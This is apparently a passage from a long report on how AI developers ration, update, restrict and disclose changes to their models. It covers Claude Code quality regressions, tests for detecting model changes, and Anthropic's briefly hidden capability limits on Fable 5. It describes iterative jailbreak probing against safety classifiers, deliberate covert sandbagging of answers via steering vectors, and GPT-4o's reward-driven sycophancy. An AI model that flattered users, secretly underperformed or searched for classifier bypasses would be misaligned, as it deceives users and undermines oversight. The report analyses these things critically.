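| From July 20 | Still included at 50% on Max plans and premium Team and Enterprise seats; Pro plans and standard seats need usage credits |

Usage credits are prepaid, and Anthropic deducts from them at its normal price per token. Subscribers can use up to 50% of their ordinary weekly limit on the model, and those who reach that cap can switch to another Claude model for the rest of the week.

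Anthropic meant to end the July offer on July 7. It extended the offer to July 12 only hours before the deadline, according to Android Authority (2026), and later to July 19. The second extension also kept weekly limits in Claude Code 50% higher than normal, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026).

The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* describes a 33% cut in regular limits on July 20. The cut ended the temporary increase, returning limits from 150% of their normal level to 100%, a drop of a third. In Claude Code, a Max subscriber could use the equivalent of 75% of a normal weekly limit on Fable before the change and 50% afterward.

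Pro subscribers lost more. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion* offered them $100 in credits, which they had to claim by August 2 and use by September 17. At Fable 5's prices, a task with 200,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens cost $3 without discounts, so $100 covered about 33 such tasks. That was enough to try the model properly, but a programmer could use up the credits in a few days.

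Competition probably explains why Anthropic kept Fable in any subscription. GPT-5.6 Sol performed similarly at a third of the cost, according to The Decoder. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (2026), Willison asks why anyone would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without Anthropic's best model, and wonders whether the company would have to cut back on training to free up capacity. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had been hard to manage and said it was investing in more capacity. It had said from the start that it would extend the offer if capacity allowed, but the capacity available to subscribers depends partly on what else the company uses it for. When it faces a strong competitor, the company stands to lose more subscribers by keeping that capacity for other purposes.

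By late 2026, the July arrangement also applied to Fable 5.1 and 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, Max and Ultra subscribers and premium seat holders can use Fable for up to 50% of their weekly limits, which it uses up faster than other Claude models do. Pro subscribers and standard seat holders pay with credits from the first request, and the free plan has no Fable models. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.2, it included Fable models in Pro again through November 16. A short offer like this lets people try the model without committing the company to supplying it every week.

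### Did a compute shortage explain the restriction of Mythos Preview?

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to the partners in Project Glasswing, citing safety. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) describes skeptics who suspected that the company couldn't handle the extra demand. In a note to investors, OpenAI cited a similar suggestion by the technology analyst Ben Thompson.

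The best evidence for the skeptics comes from drafts of Anthropic's announcement that leaked in March. In them, Anthropic called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and promised to make it much more efficient before any general release, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). But Anthropic also planned a slow release because of the model's hacking ability, starting with customers who would evaluate its uses in cybersecurity. It had both reasons before the public knew about the model, so it didn't invent the safety argument in April to answer complaints about capacity.

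Anthropic's choice of customers also points to caution. It charged a high price for Mythos Preview, $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but it also turned away organizations that were willing to pay. If compute had been the only constraint, Anthropic could have sold access to anyone and raised the price until demand fell to what it could supply.

The White House also raised the question of capacity in late April, when it opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies to the roughly 50 organizations that had Mythos. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that officials thought Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* also reports security concerns. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "Compute is not a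 constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

That statement was about adding a limited number of organizations, so it doesn't conflict with Anthropic's later decision to ration Fable among its subscribers. Anthropic added about 150 organizations in June, which makes the statement more believable, although the SpaceX deal came in between. It is weak evidence of whether Anthropic could have served the general public in April.

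The release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a better test because they are the same underlying model at the same price. Anthropic kept Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, from ordinary customers even though it could serve them Fable 5. Compute was therefore not the only obstacle, and caution was enough to explain the restriction. OpenAI also restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber while telling investors that it had plenty of capacity, which suggests that a developer with more compute would still have limited access to these hacking abilities.

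Neither case fully explains why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview's harmless uses, such as ordinary programming, until June. Anthropic said it needed better safeguards first, but by June it also had more capacity and a cheaper model, so the timing fits both explanations. Records could help distinguish between the two by showing how much capacity Anthropic expected to have in April and whether it would have released the model then if the safeguards had been ready.

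The claim that compute was the real reason for the restriction is therefore weak, but a shortage may well have made the wait easier to accept. A developer whose servers are already full loses little revenue by turning away risky customers, because others will use the capacity. It also has less reason to rush the safeguards needed to give everyone access, which may be part of why Anthropic added staff to that work so late.

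## Keeping model quality steady through updates

While Anthropic was short of computing capacity in spring 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent. They were right. Anthropic had changed the software around the models three times in six weeks, and each change made the product worse in a different way. It hadn't changed the models' weights, the parameters a model learns in training.

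### How a product gets worse around an unchanged model

What a user receives depends on several things besides the weights, and a developer can change most of them in an afternoon:

- The default reasoning effort applies unless the user picks another level.
- A model doesn't store a conversation between requests, so the product sends it the whole history each time, including its earlier reasoning. If the product leaves something out, the model has to work without it.
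- The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the product adds to each request, affects how long and detailed the answers are.
- Routing software sends each request to one of many servers, and some servers may have settings meant for other kinds of request.
- Serving software turns the model's calculations into text, and a bug there can produce the wrong word even if the calculations were right.

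In coding tools, much of this software is called the harness. It gives the model its instructions and tools and determines what the model receives at each step. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the harness's effect by testing 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding tool, with the same model. They ran the same 50 programming tasks twice on each release. The share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant improvement over time.

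Some of that range is due to chance. The two runs disagreed on about 12% of tasks, which implies a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points for each release. So even 35 identical releases would probably show a gap of about 10 points between the best and the worst. The observed gap was 16 points, so the harness probably affected the results, but less than the full gap suggests.

Token use rose more clearly, from about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest ones. One release used 52% more tokens than the previous day's version but solved the same share of tasks. It had passed all of the project's automated checks, which tested whether the code ran but not how well the model worked with it. For subscribers with a weekly limit, higher token use is also a decline in quality, because the same allowance covers fewer tasks.

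### The Claude Code decline of March and April 2026

Anthropic published a postmortem, an account of what went wrong and why, on April 23. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to these changes:

| In effect (2026) | Change | Purpose | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 4 to April 7 | Medium instead of high reasoning effort by default | Shorter waits and fewer users reaching their limits | Users preferred better answers |
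| March 26 to April 10 | Deleting old reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour | Faster, cheaper resumption | A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn |
| April 16 to April 20 | A word limit in the system prompt | Less wordy answers | Worse programming |

The first change, which lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium, was a deliberate trade-off. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes worked for so long that Claude Code seemed to have frozen. Medium effort did slightly worse in Anthropic's tests but was much faster on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change inside the product and let users switch back. When users complained, it made the setting more prominent, but most people stayed on medium. Anthropic eventually restored the higher default.

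The second was a bug. Anthropic keeps a processed copy of each recent conversation, called a cache, so that the next request takes less computing. It removes this copy after a period of inactivity and then has to process the conversation again. Claude Code was meant to delete old reasoning once at that point to reduce this processing. Instead, it kept only the latest block of reasoning in every request for the rest of the session. If a user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step disappeared. Claude kept editing code without a record of why it had started, so it repeated itself and made odd choices.

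The change was meant to save users tokens, but the repeated deletions also stopped later requests from matching the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users' limits ran out faster than expected.

Anthropic set the word limit because Opus 4.7 tended to write a lot. It told the model to use at most 25 words between tool calls and normally at most 100 in a final answer. Staff meant to shorten the answers but didn't expect the code to get worse, and several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, they removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic gave no comparable figure for the other two changes, so outsiders can't tell how large the whole decline was.

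Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from the usual mix of feedback. The changes affected different users at different times, so the problem looked like a vague general decline. The memory bug was especially hard to find because it occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Staff didn't notice it in their own work either, because an internal experiment and an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning made it hard to reproduce. Finding the cause took more than a week.

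Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. It also promised to test every system prompt change on each model, to keep checking the effect of individual lines, and to improve its automated code review. Changes that might make Claude less capable would get a longer trial period, more tests and a gradual rollout.

These remedies fit the memory bug and the word limit well, but the effort change less well, because Anthropic's tests had already shown that medium effort was slightly worse. Anthropic had misjudged how much users would mind, and asking a sample of them beforehand would probably have been more useful than another benchmark.

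### The serving faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic had published a similar account, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the previous September. The faults it described were in the servers, so they also affected customers who used the models through the API.

On August 5, 2025, routing software began sending some short Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for very long ones. This affected 0.8% of requests until August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers made it much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of requests were misrouted. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some people had a bad experience for a whole conversation while others noticed nothing.

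The other two faults began in late August. One was a wrong setting that occasionally made the models put Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer, or make obvious errors in code. The other was a bug in a compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for a chip, and it sometimes made the system discard the most likely next token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this bug until Anthropic removed the workaround, thinking it had fixed the underlying problem.

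Anthropic had tested these updates and released them to small groups first, but its tests weren't sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Afterward the company said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems customers use.

That was a good remedy for server faults, but it evidently didn't prevent the decline in 2026, when the problems were in Claude Code and the API was unaffected.

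### When users like a worse model

OpenAI had a different problem in April 2025, when an update changed the weights of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version became more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

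OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding answers that score well on several measures. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked good on its own, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery under control.

Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets a new version and the company compares their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but none explicitly identified flattery as the problem, and OpenAI had no launch test for flattery. The company gave the favorable user data more weight than the testers' concerns and released the model. It completed the rollout on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday the model was clearly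 not behaving as intended. Staff adjusted the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a weak check because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had also used in training. A model trained to win users' approval can be expected to score well on such ratings. People also tend to rate an answer right after reading it, before they can know whether the advice was good.

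OpenAI then changed its approval process. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can now block a launch, even if the A/B test looks good and the only evidence of them is testers' impressions. OpenAI also added tests for sycophancy and planned an optional early trial for some updates. These changes give testers' doubts more weight, but OpenAI didn't specify how serious a doubt must be to block a launch, so a manager who wants to launch could still dismiss one as too minor.

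Usage figures can mislead in a similar way, because people often leave settings alone whether they like them or not. Most Claude Code users kept the medium default, but that does not show they were satisfied with it. Specific complaints were more useful, and Anthropic credits users who sent reproducible examples with helping it find the faults. Developers should therefore investigate complaints quickly and be cautious about treating approval as proof that an update is good.

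### Telling a real decline from chance

A developer that gives the old and new versions the same tasks should compare the results task by task, because comparing only the two averages wastes information. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapt a statistical test from 1947 for this purpose. It ignores every task on which both versions succeed or both fail, and counts two groups:

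- b is the number of tasks that only the old version solved.
- c is the number that only the new version solved.

If the versions are equally good, each changed result is as likely to be a loss as a gain. On 1,000 tasks, 60 losses (b) and 40 gains (c) would be a drop of 2 percentage points. The chance of 60 or more losses among 100 changed results would be about 2.8% if the versions were equally good, so this is fairly good evidence of a decline. Comparing only the averages, as if the two versions had done different tasks, would give weaker evidence. If the old version solved 80% of the tasks, that method would put the chance of a drop that large occurring by luck at about 14%.

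Some results change even when nobody has altered the model. When Kübler and colleagues reran an identical model, 1.3% of its scored answers switched between right and wrong, and moving it to different hardware or serving software switched up to 2.8%. Small rounding differences in the calculations can cause this. With 20,282 questions, the researchers could still detect a 0.3-point drop in a model that stored some of its working data less precisely, though only just (p = 0.025).

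To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in quality and a 5% chance of a false alarm, a developer needs roughly 6.2 × p / d² tasks, where p is the share of tasks whose result changes and d is the size of the drop. In the Qwen Code experiment, p was about 12% between identical runs. At that rate, detecting a 3-point drop would take about 830 tasks, and a 1-point drop about 7,400. Developers can reduce this work by removing tasks that a model always solves or always fails. Kübler and colleagues found that doing so could cut a benchmark of 12,032 questions almost in half while keeping most of the informative ones.

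Averages also hide faults that affect few requests. Suppose a request sent to the wrong server is 20 percentage points less likely to succeed. If this happens to 0.8% of requests, the average success rate falls by 0.16 points, which would take about 290,000 tasks to detect. If it happens to 16% of requests, the average falls by 3.2 points, and about 730 tasks are enough. A developer that tests each group of servers separately would see the full 20-point drop and might need about 50 tasks. Separate tests also make it easier to detect faults in unusual sessions, such as those a user resumes after an hour.

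A gradual rollout adds evidence from real use. The developer moves a small random group of users to the new version, leaves similar users on the old one and compares errors, token use and complaints. This can reveal problems that prepared tests don't cover. The comparison works only if the developer measures the right things and waits long enough, as the small-group releases of 2025 showed.

Customers can also keep their own tests, since an update that improves a model on average may break a product built on it. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data, which could break software expecting the old format. A database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced change, but one failure could easily have happened by chance.

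### Checking a served model from outside

Outsiders can't inspect the model behind an API, but they can test statistically whether its answers have changed. Three recent methods need surprisingly few requests:

| Method | Requests per check | What the tester compares them with | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log probabilities | 24 before and 24 after a possible change | The same service a day earlier | Most services don't reveal them |
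| Near-tied prompts | 5 prompts, 3 times each | 50 earlier answers to each prompt | Testers couldn't find suitable prompts for 22% of services |
| Forced choices | 5 questions, 50 times each | 1,000 trusted answers to each question | A new system prompt can cause an alarm |

The first method uses the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. They compared averages because these values vary slightly between requests. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models run by hosting companies. They found none in OpenAI's 19 services, compared with about six expected at the average rate. When asked about earlier suspected changes, two hosting companies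 declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly.

Hourly monitoring this way would cost about $0.14 a year for one service at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the necessary data. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that needs only the text of the answers. They look for prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied in probability. With randomness set to its minimum, the model sometimes produces one token and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. Over 23 days, they found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one.

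*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents the third method, which checks resellers that might substitute a cheaper model. It repeatedly prompts a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colors, because models differ in which options they pick most often. For each of four models the researchers examined closely, 250 requests gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time and cost less than five cents. In simulations, the method could also estimate what share of requests a reseller was diverting to another model. When half of the requests were diverted, the typical error was about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per question and 3 points with 200.

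The more often someone checks a model for changes, the stricter their standard of evidence needs to be. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would average more than one false alarm a day if it ran every hour. In their hourly monitoring, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues therefore reported a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

These tests can detect a change, but they don't show whether quality got worse. Miao and colleagues found that even a small change to the system prompt or settings could trigger an alarm when the model was the same. A dishonest provider could also recognize the test questions and send only those to the right model. The 2026 decline was in Claude Code, so a test of Anthropic's API would have missed it. Outside tests are best used as a cheap way to decide when to run real tasks through the product.

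### A release procedure for routine updates

All three Claude Code changes were meant to save time or tokens, and a change like that can look too minor to need a formal release. The following procedure would have given a developer a good chance of catching most of the problems above:

1. The team treats anything that can affect answers as an update, including effort settings, system prompts, conversation history and routing. It writes down what the change should improve and what it might make worse.
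2. Before testing, the company sets the largest drop it will accept, for example 1 point overall and 3 points for any major group of users.
3. Testers compare the old and new versions on the same tasks, using the public build of each product. They include long and interrupted sessions, and they measure token use and behavior such as flattery.
4. Someone responsible for quality, who doesn't report to the team that made the change, signs off. If the update knowingly makes answers worse in return for speed or cost, a senior product manager also has to approve that trade. Safety staff sign off on anything that might invalidate earlier safety tests.
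5. The company releases the update to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, waiting several days at each stage and keeping a comparison group on the old version.

A developer should not launch an update if testing shows a drop in quality beyond the limit, if the test is too small to detect such a drop, or if there is no quick way to restore the old version. An expert tester's specific concern should also block the launch until someone has investigated it, even if users like the new version.

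After launch, the company should revert if the comparison group does clearly better or if several users report the same reproducible fault. It can look for the cause afterward. Anthropic reversed the word limit after four days, but the effort change lasted 34 days and the memory bug 15. Reverting usually takes little effort if the old version still works, although it can take a day for a large service, as it did for OpenAI.

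The full comparison is affordable for important updates. Running 830 coding tasks on two versions, at 668,000 tokens per task, would use about 1.1 billion tokens, or roughly $9,000 at Fable 5.2's input price. That is too much for every minor release of a tool that changes several times a week, so the company could use a shorter test for low-risk changes. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that declines were most often associated with changes to the code that communicates with the model or manages the conversation history, the kind of code that contained Anthropic's memory bug.

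Urgent safety fixes need a faster process. If someone finds a serious jailbreak, the developer may have to tighten a classifier the same day and accept more false positives for a while. It should still run the quality comparison within a few days and give someone a deadline for making the fix more precise.

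## Telling users when they get a weaker or different model

Most of the faults that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 were accidents. Developers also weaken answers or redirect requests on purpose, usually because a request looks dangerous or a cheaper model can handle it. They then have to decide how much to tell the user, who may have paid for the stronger model.

### Four ways to limit an answer

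A developer that doesn't want its best model to answer a request fully has four main choices:

| Choice | How easy it is to get around | Effect on honest users | Effect on research and evaluations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse | Easiest to probe, because every attempt gets a clear result | They get no answer, but can look elsewhere at once | Testers can count refusals separately |
| Fall back to another model with notice | About the same | They get a weaker answer and know it | Results are usable if testers record which model answered |
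| Fall back without notice | Harder, though speed and style may give the other model away | They may rely on, and pay for, the wrong model's answer | Scores mix two models in unknown proportions |
| Alter the answer without notice | Hardest | They may build on a weakened answer, and unaffected users may suspect one | Testers can't tell a weak model from a weakened one |

Visible fallback complicates testing, but testers can account for it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, with 20.9% of Fable 5's trials falling back to Opus 4.8 partway through. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so the fallback probably explains most of the gap.

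Outside testers had more trouble finding out which model had done the work. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, they had to search the logs because Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log event instead of in the answer. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable refused about 35% of the tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute has since made these switches easier to track. Its *Fallbacks* describes a feature of its testing software that retries a declined request on another Claude model and records which one answered.

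If a developer secretly alters answers, testers have no log to search for the altered ones. Their results are least reliable when they are measuring the ability that the developer limits. For example, under the rules Anthropic announced at launch, a study of how much Fable speeds up AI research could have underestimated the effect.

### Fable 5's hidden limits

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it said in its launch post that requests on three subjects would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Anthropic described a fourth limit only in Section 1.5 of the 319-page system card. That limit covered the development of frontier language models, including software for the main stage of training, systems that spread training over many chips, and the design of AI chips.

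Anthropic rewrote the passage two days later, but Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*, preserves the original. It specified that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user" and that Fable would not fall back to a different model. Anthropic would instead make Fable less effective, and it gave these examples of how:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
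- Steering vectors adjust the model's internal activity while it works, which pushes it toward or away from a type of behavior.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of parameters to change how the model behaves.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. That is a small share of all traffic, but it could be a large share of those organizations' traffic. If they made up 0.1% of customers, used Fable as much as the average customer and accounted for all of the affected traffic, the limits would affect about 30% of their traffic (0.03 / 0.1). The share would be lower if they used Fable more than average.

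Press accounts disagree on how the original limits worked. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, correctly describes a model that weakened its own answers. Anthropic confirms in the revised system card that the initial version involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, mistakenly writes that Fable would default to a less capable model, which is how the system that replaced those limits works. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* makes the same mistake and adds that Anthropic hadn't documented the restriction.

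Engadget is also wrong about the documentation, but the mistake is understandable. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the launch post left out the fourth limit while appearing to give a full list. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, which developers could read on launch day, also listed only cybersecurity, biology and attempts to extract the model's reasoning as grounds for a block. A customer could have read both documents carefully without learning about the hidden limits.

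Researchers found the passage within hours and objected loudly. On June 10, Anthropic apologized and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, while flagged API requests would return a reason for the refusal. It revised the system card on June 11 but kept the limit on frontier AI development.

### The case for hiding a limit

Anthropic gave its reasons in the statement announcing the reversal, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. When attackers can see a block, they know whether each attempt has worked, so they can change a few words, try again and keep whatever gets through. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time, and has to block more harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Attackers learn much less from a hidden safeguard, so the developer can make it narrower, release the model sooner and interrupt fewer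 honest users.

Telling users when a safeguard has been triggered can help attackers get around it. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* cites a method from the UK institute, called boundary-point jailbreaking, that gradually improves a prompt according to whether a classifier flags it, and that found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers. The search is much slower without a clear signal. Suppose a hidden limit cuts the success rate on a task from 80% to 70%, and an attacker compares two wordings of a prompt to see whether one avoids the limit. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the attacker would need to run the task about 230 times with each wording.

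Some commenters on the essay replied that a foreign government would have the resources to study the pattern. It probably would, but the hidden limit would still slow it down, especially if it had never seen what the model could do without the limit.

The same secrecy also makes it hard for honest researchers to find out whether they are affected. A researcher who gets a disappointing answer won't usually run the task 460 times to learn why. The essayist talked to friends in safety research, and almost none of them could determine whether their work would trigger the limits, so they were very hesitant to use Fable. Much of their work involves training models or studying how models work internally, which resembles the development Anthropic wanted to limit. Users also can't report false positives they never see, so the developer doesn't get the kind of complaints that helped it improve earlier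 classifiers.

Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's reasoning about attackers but thinks the loss of trust outweighs it. He argues that having 3% of requests come from people who worry about secret interference is worse than openly downgrading 0.3% of requests. His numbers are illustrative, but he makes the right comparison. Anthropic's 0.03% estimate included only the requests it expected to weaken, and left out everyone who would start to suspect interference when they got an ordinary bad answer.

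He also notes, correctly, that every AI company's training makes its models worse at some things without users knowing. But such training affects every user of the model, and outside testers can measure the result. A hidden limit that applies only to flagged requests can give a particular customer worse responses without changing the public test scores.

Hidden limits may also have unintended effects. Anthropic reports in the system card that early prototypes of these limits caused signs of distress and repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5. The version it launched didn't increase signs of distress, but outsiders had no way to check what else it changed.

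Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, tells Claude to make clear when it isn't helping fully "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response" (deliberately performing below its ability). Anthropic trained the model to follow this rule, then added a system around it that plausibly did the opposite. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* warns that a company could use the same technique to make a model favor a government or mislead a particular group, and that governments might press it to do so. Anthropic did neither, and it disclosed its limits, but a general disclosure doesn't help a user judge a particular answer.

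### Safety and competition

Anthropic said it worried that Fable could help other developers build dangerous systems without adequate safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. It later also cited national security. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Anthropic's safeguards keep foreign adversaries from, for example, using Claude to improve their chips.

But Anthropic also benefits commercially if rivals can't use its best model to catch up. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, and the company would presumably keep that ban even if the danger disappeared. The safety concern may be sincere, but even people inside the company would find it hard to separate from the commercial interest.

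Harsher critics linked Anthropic's hidden limits to market power. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, calls them "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment tactics" in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He asks why Anthropic didn't use an ordinary classifier, as it did for cybersecurity. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, told his followers that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopoly.

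Lambert's question has a possible technical answer. An attacker can run an exploit and see at once whether it works, so secretly weakening the exploit would achieve little. But flaws in a plan for training a large model may take weeks and a lot of computing capacity to discover. This difference would explain why Anthropic hid only one of its limits, although it didn't give this reason in its statement.

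Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, proposed the opposite policy. He argued that if the leading company wants to slow AI progress, it should stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. He claimed that the frontier would then stop advancing by definition, but a rival could use the model to build a stronger one. Howard was right, though, that Anthropic was asking others to accept a limit it didn't apply to itself, and the reversal didn't change that. Lambert welcomed the reversal but wrote that it didn't fully restore trust.

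A company can reasonably refuse to help its competitors, and it may also have good safety reasons to refuse. Neither reason justifies letting customers believe they are getting the model's best work when they aren't. Secrecy is especially hard to defend when the company benefits from limiting the model, because outsiders then have reason to suspect its motives and no way to check them.

Later evidence also suggests that making the limits visible did less harm than Anthropic feared. It had warned that visible limits would mean more false positives for a while. Anthropic said that by September 2026, frontier AI development was one of the three categories with the lowest false-positive rates. It didn't publish the rates, so the rate for this category might still have been higher than in June, but the problem was evidently manageable within about three months.

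Anthropic also discourages probing by charging for blocked requests in those three categories, even if the block comes before any output. This makes thousands of attempts expensive without deceiving anyone, but honest users also pay when the classifier blocks their requests by mistake.

### How OpenAI switches between models

OpenAI made automatic switching a normal part of ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. A router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, depending on the request. OpenAI announced the router, but users couldn't easily see which model had answered. The router broke on the first day, which made GPT-5 seem much less capable. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

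That September, OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model even if the user had picked another. Later that month, subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o noticed the switches and complained. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the router switched individual messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. The replacement model may well have been better for these conversations, but a person in distress is unlikely to think to ask which model is replying.

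In February 2026, OpenAI similarly sent some GPT-5.3-Codex requests that looked like risky cybersecurity work to the less capable GPT-5.2. It disclosed this in its documentation and let developers regain access by verifying their identity. Some developers complained that they got no notice of a switch in their coding tool, and OpenAI later added notifications.

OpenAI was therefore open about routing in general but often left users to work out whether it had affected them. This matters because a user who sees only that the answers have changed can't tell whether the company switched models to prevent misuse, respond to signs of distress or save computing capacity.

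### Withdrawing older models

Retiring a model moves all its users to a different one, whether or not they want to change. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on the same day. Many users protested. Some had adapted their work to GPT-4o, while others had become attached to its warm manner and treated it as a companion. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, and Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

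On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. This figure understates demand for the model, because most ChatGPT users don't pay and free users couldn't choose it. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI removed the model anyway.

There were good reasons to retire GPT-4o. Running an old model takes staff and computing capacity, and this one had a history of flattering vulnerable people. But the users who relied on it most were likely to find a sudden withdrawal hardest, and 15 days' notice gave them little time to prepare. Longer notice would have helped them adjust, but it might have prolonged any harm the model was doing.

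Developers usually give business customers more time. Anthropic's policy is to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model from its API. OpenAI publishes shutdown dates for its API models in advance, and kept GPT-4o available in the API after removing it from ChatGPT.

In November 2025, Anthropic also promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, it interviews the model about its development and use and records any preferences it has about future models. Anthropic's reasons included that some users value particular models and that models may have interests of their own. It formally retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers.

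A developer that preserves a model's weights can bring the model back, but that doesn't help customers in the meantime. Customers who built products on the old model mainly need a period when both versions are available, so they can run their own tasks on each. Two months is enough for many products, though a hospital or bank that has to approve every change may need longer.

### What adequate notice contains

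Developers should first tell users that something has changed, when it happens and where the answer appears. Anthropic's apps do this when Fable's safeguards trigger a switch to another model. On the API, Fable blocks requests that trigger the safeguards by default, but developers can choose automatic fallback instead. That default is sensible for unattended software, because its owner may prefer a failed task to one finished by a weaker model.

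The notice should also name the model that answered. Constellation Research quotes Anthropic's promise to label each response that way. For a task that takes hours, the developer should label each step, since a weaker model may have handled only one step and got it wrong. Developers should also name the model when a router switches models to save money.

Users also need a reason, but it doesn't have to be detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic gives API customers a category, such as "cyber", "bio" or "frontier_llm", and sometimes an explanation. From the category, a biologist can tell that rewording a billing question won't help, without learning the classifier's score or how close the request was to the boundary. If the reason is a shortage of computing capacity, the developer should say so, because waiting an hour might solve the problem.

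Finally, the user needs a way to contest the decision. Anthropic invites people to report mistaken blocks through a feedback command in Claude Code, a thumbs-down button in its apps or an appeal form for API requests. It says the reports help it tune the classifiers, but it doesn't promise to decide individual cases. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells users to expect slower responses than normal. A researcher whose project has stopped needs a decision within days, so the developer should set a deadline for replies. It should also publish how often its reviewers overturn a block.

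## Who inside the company can approve, delay or stop a release

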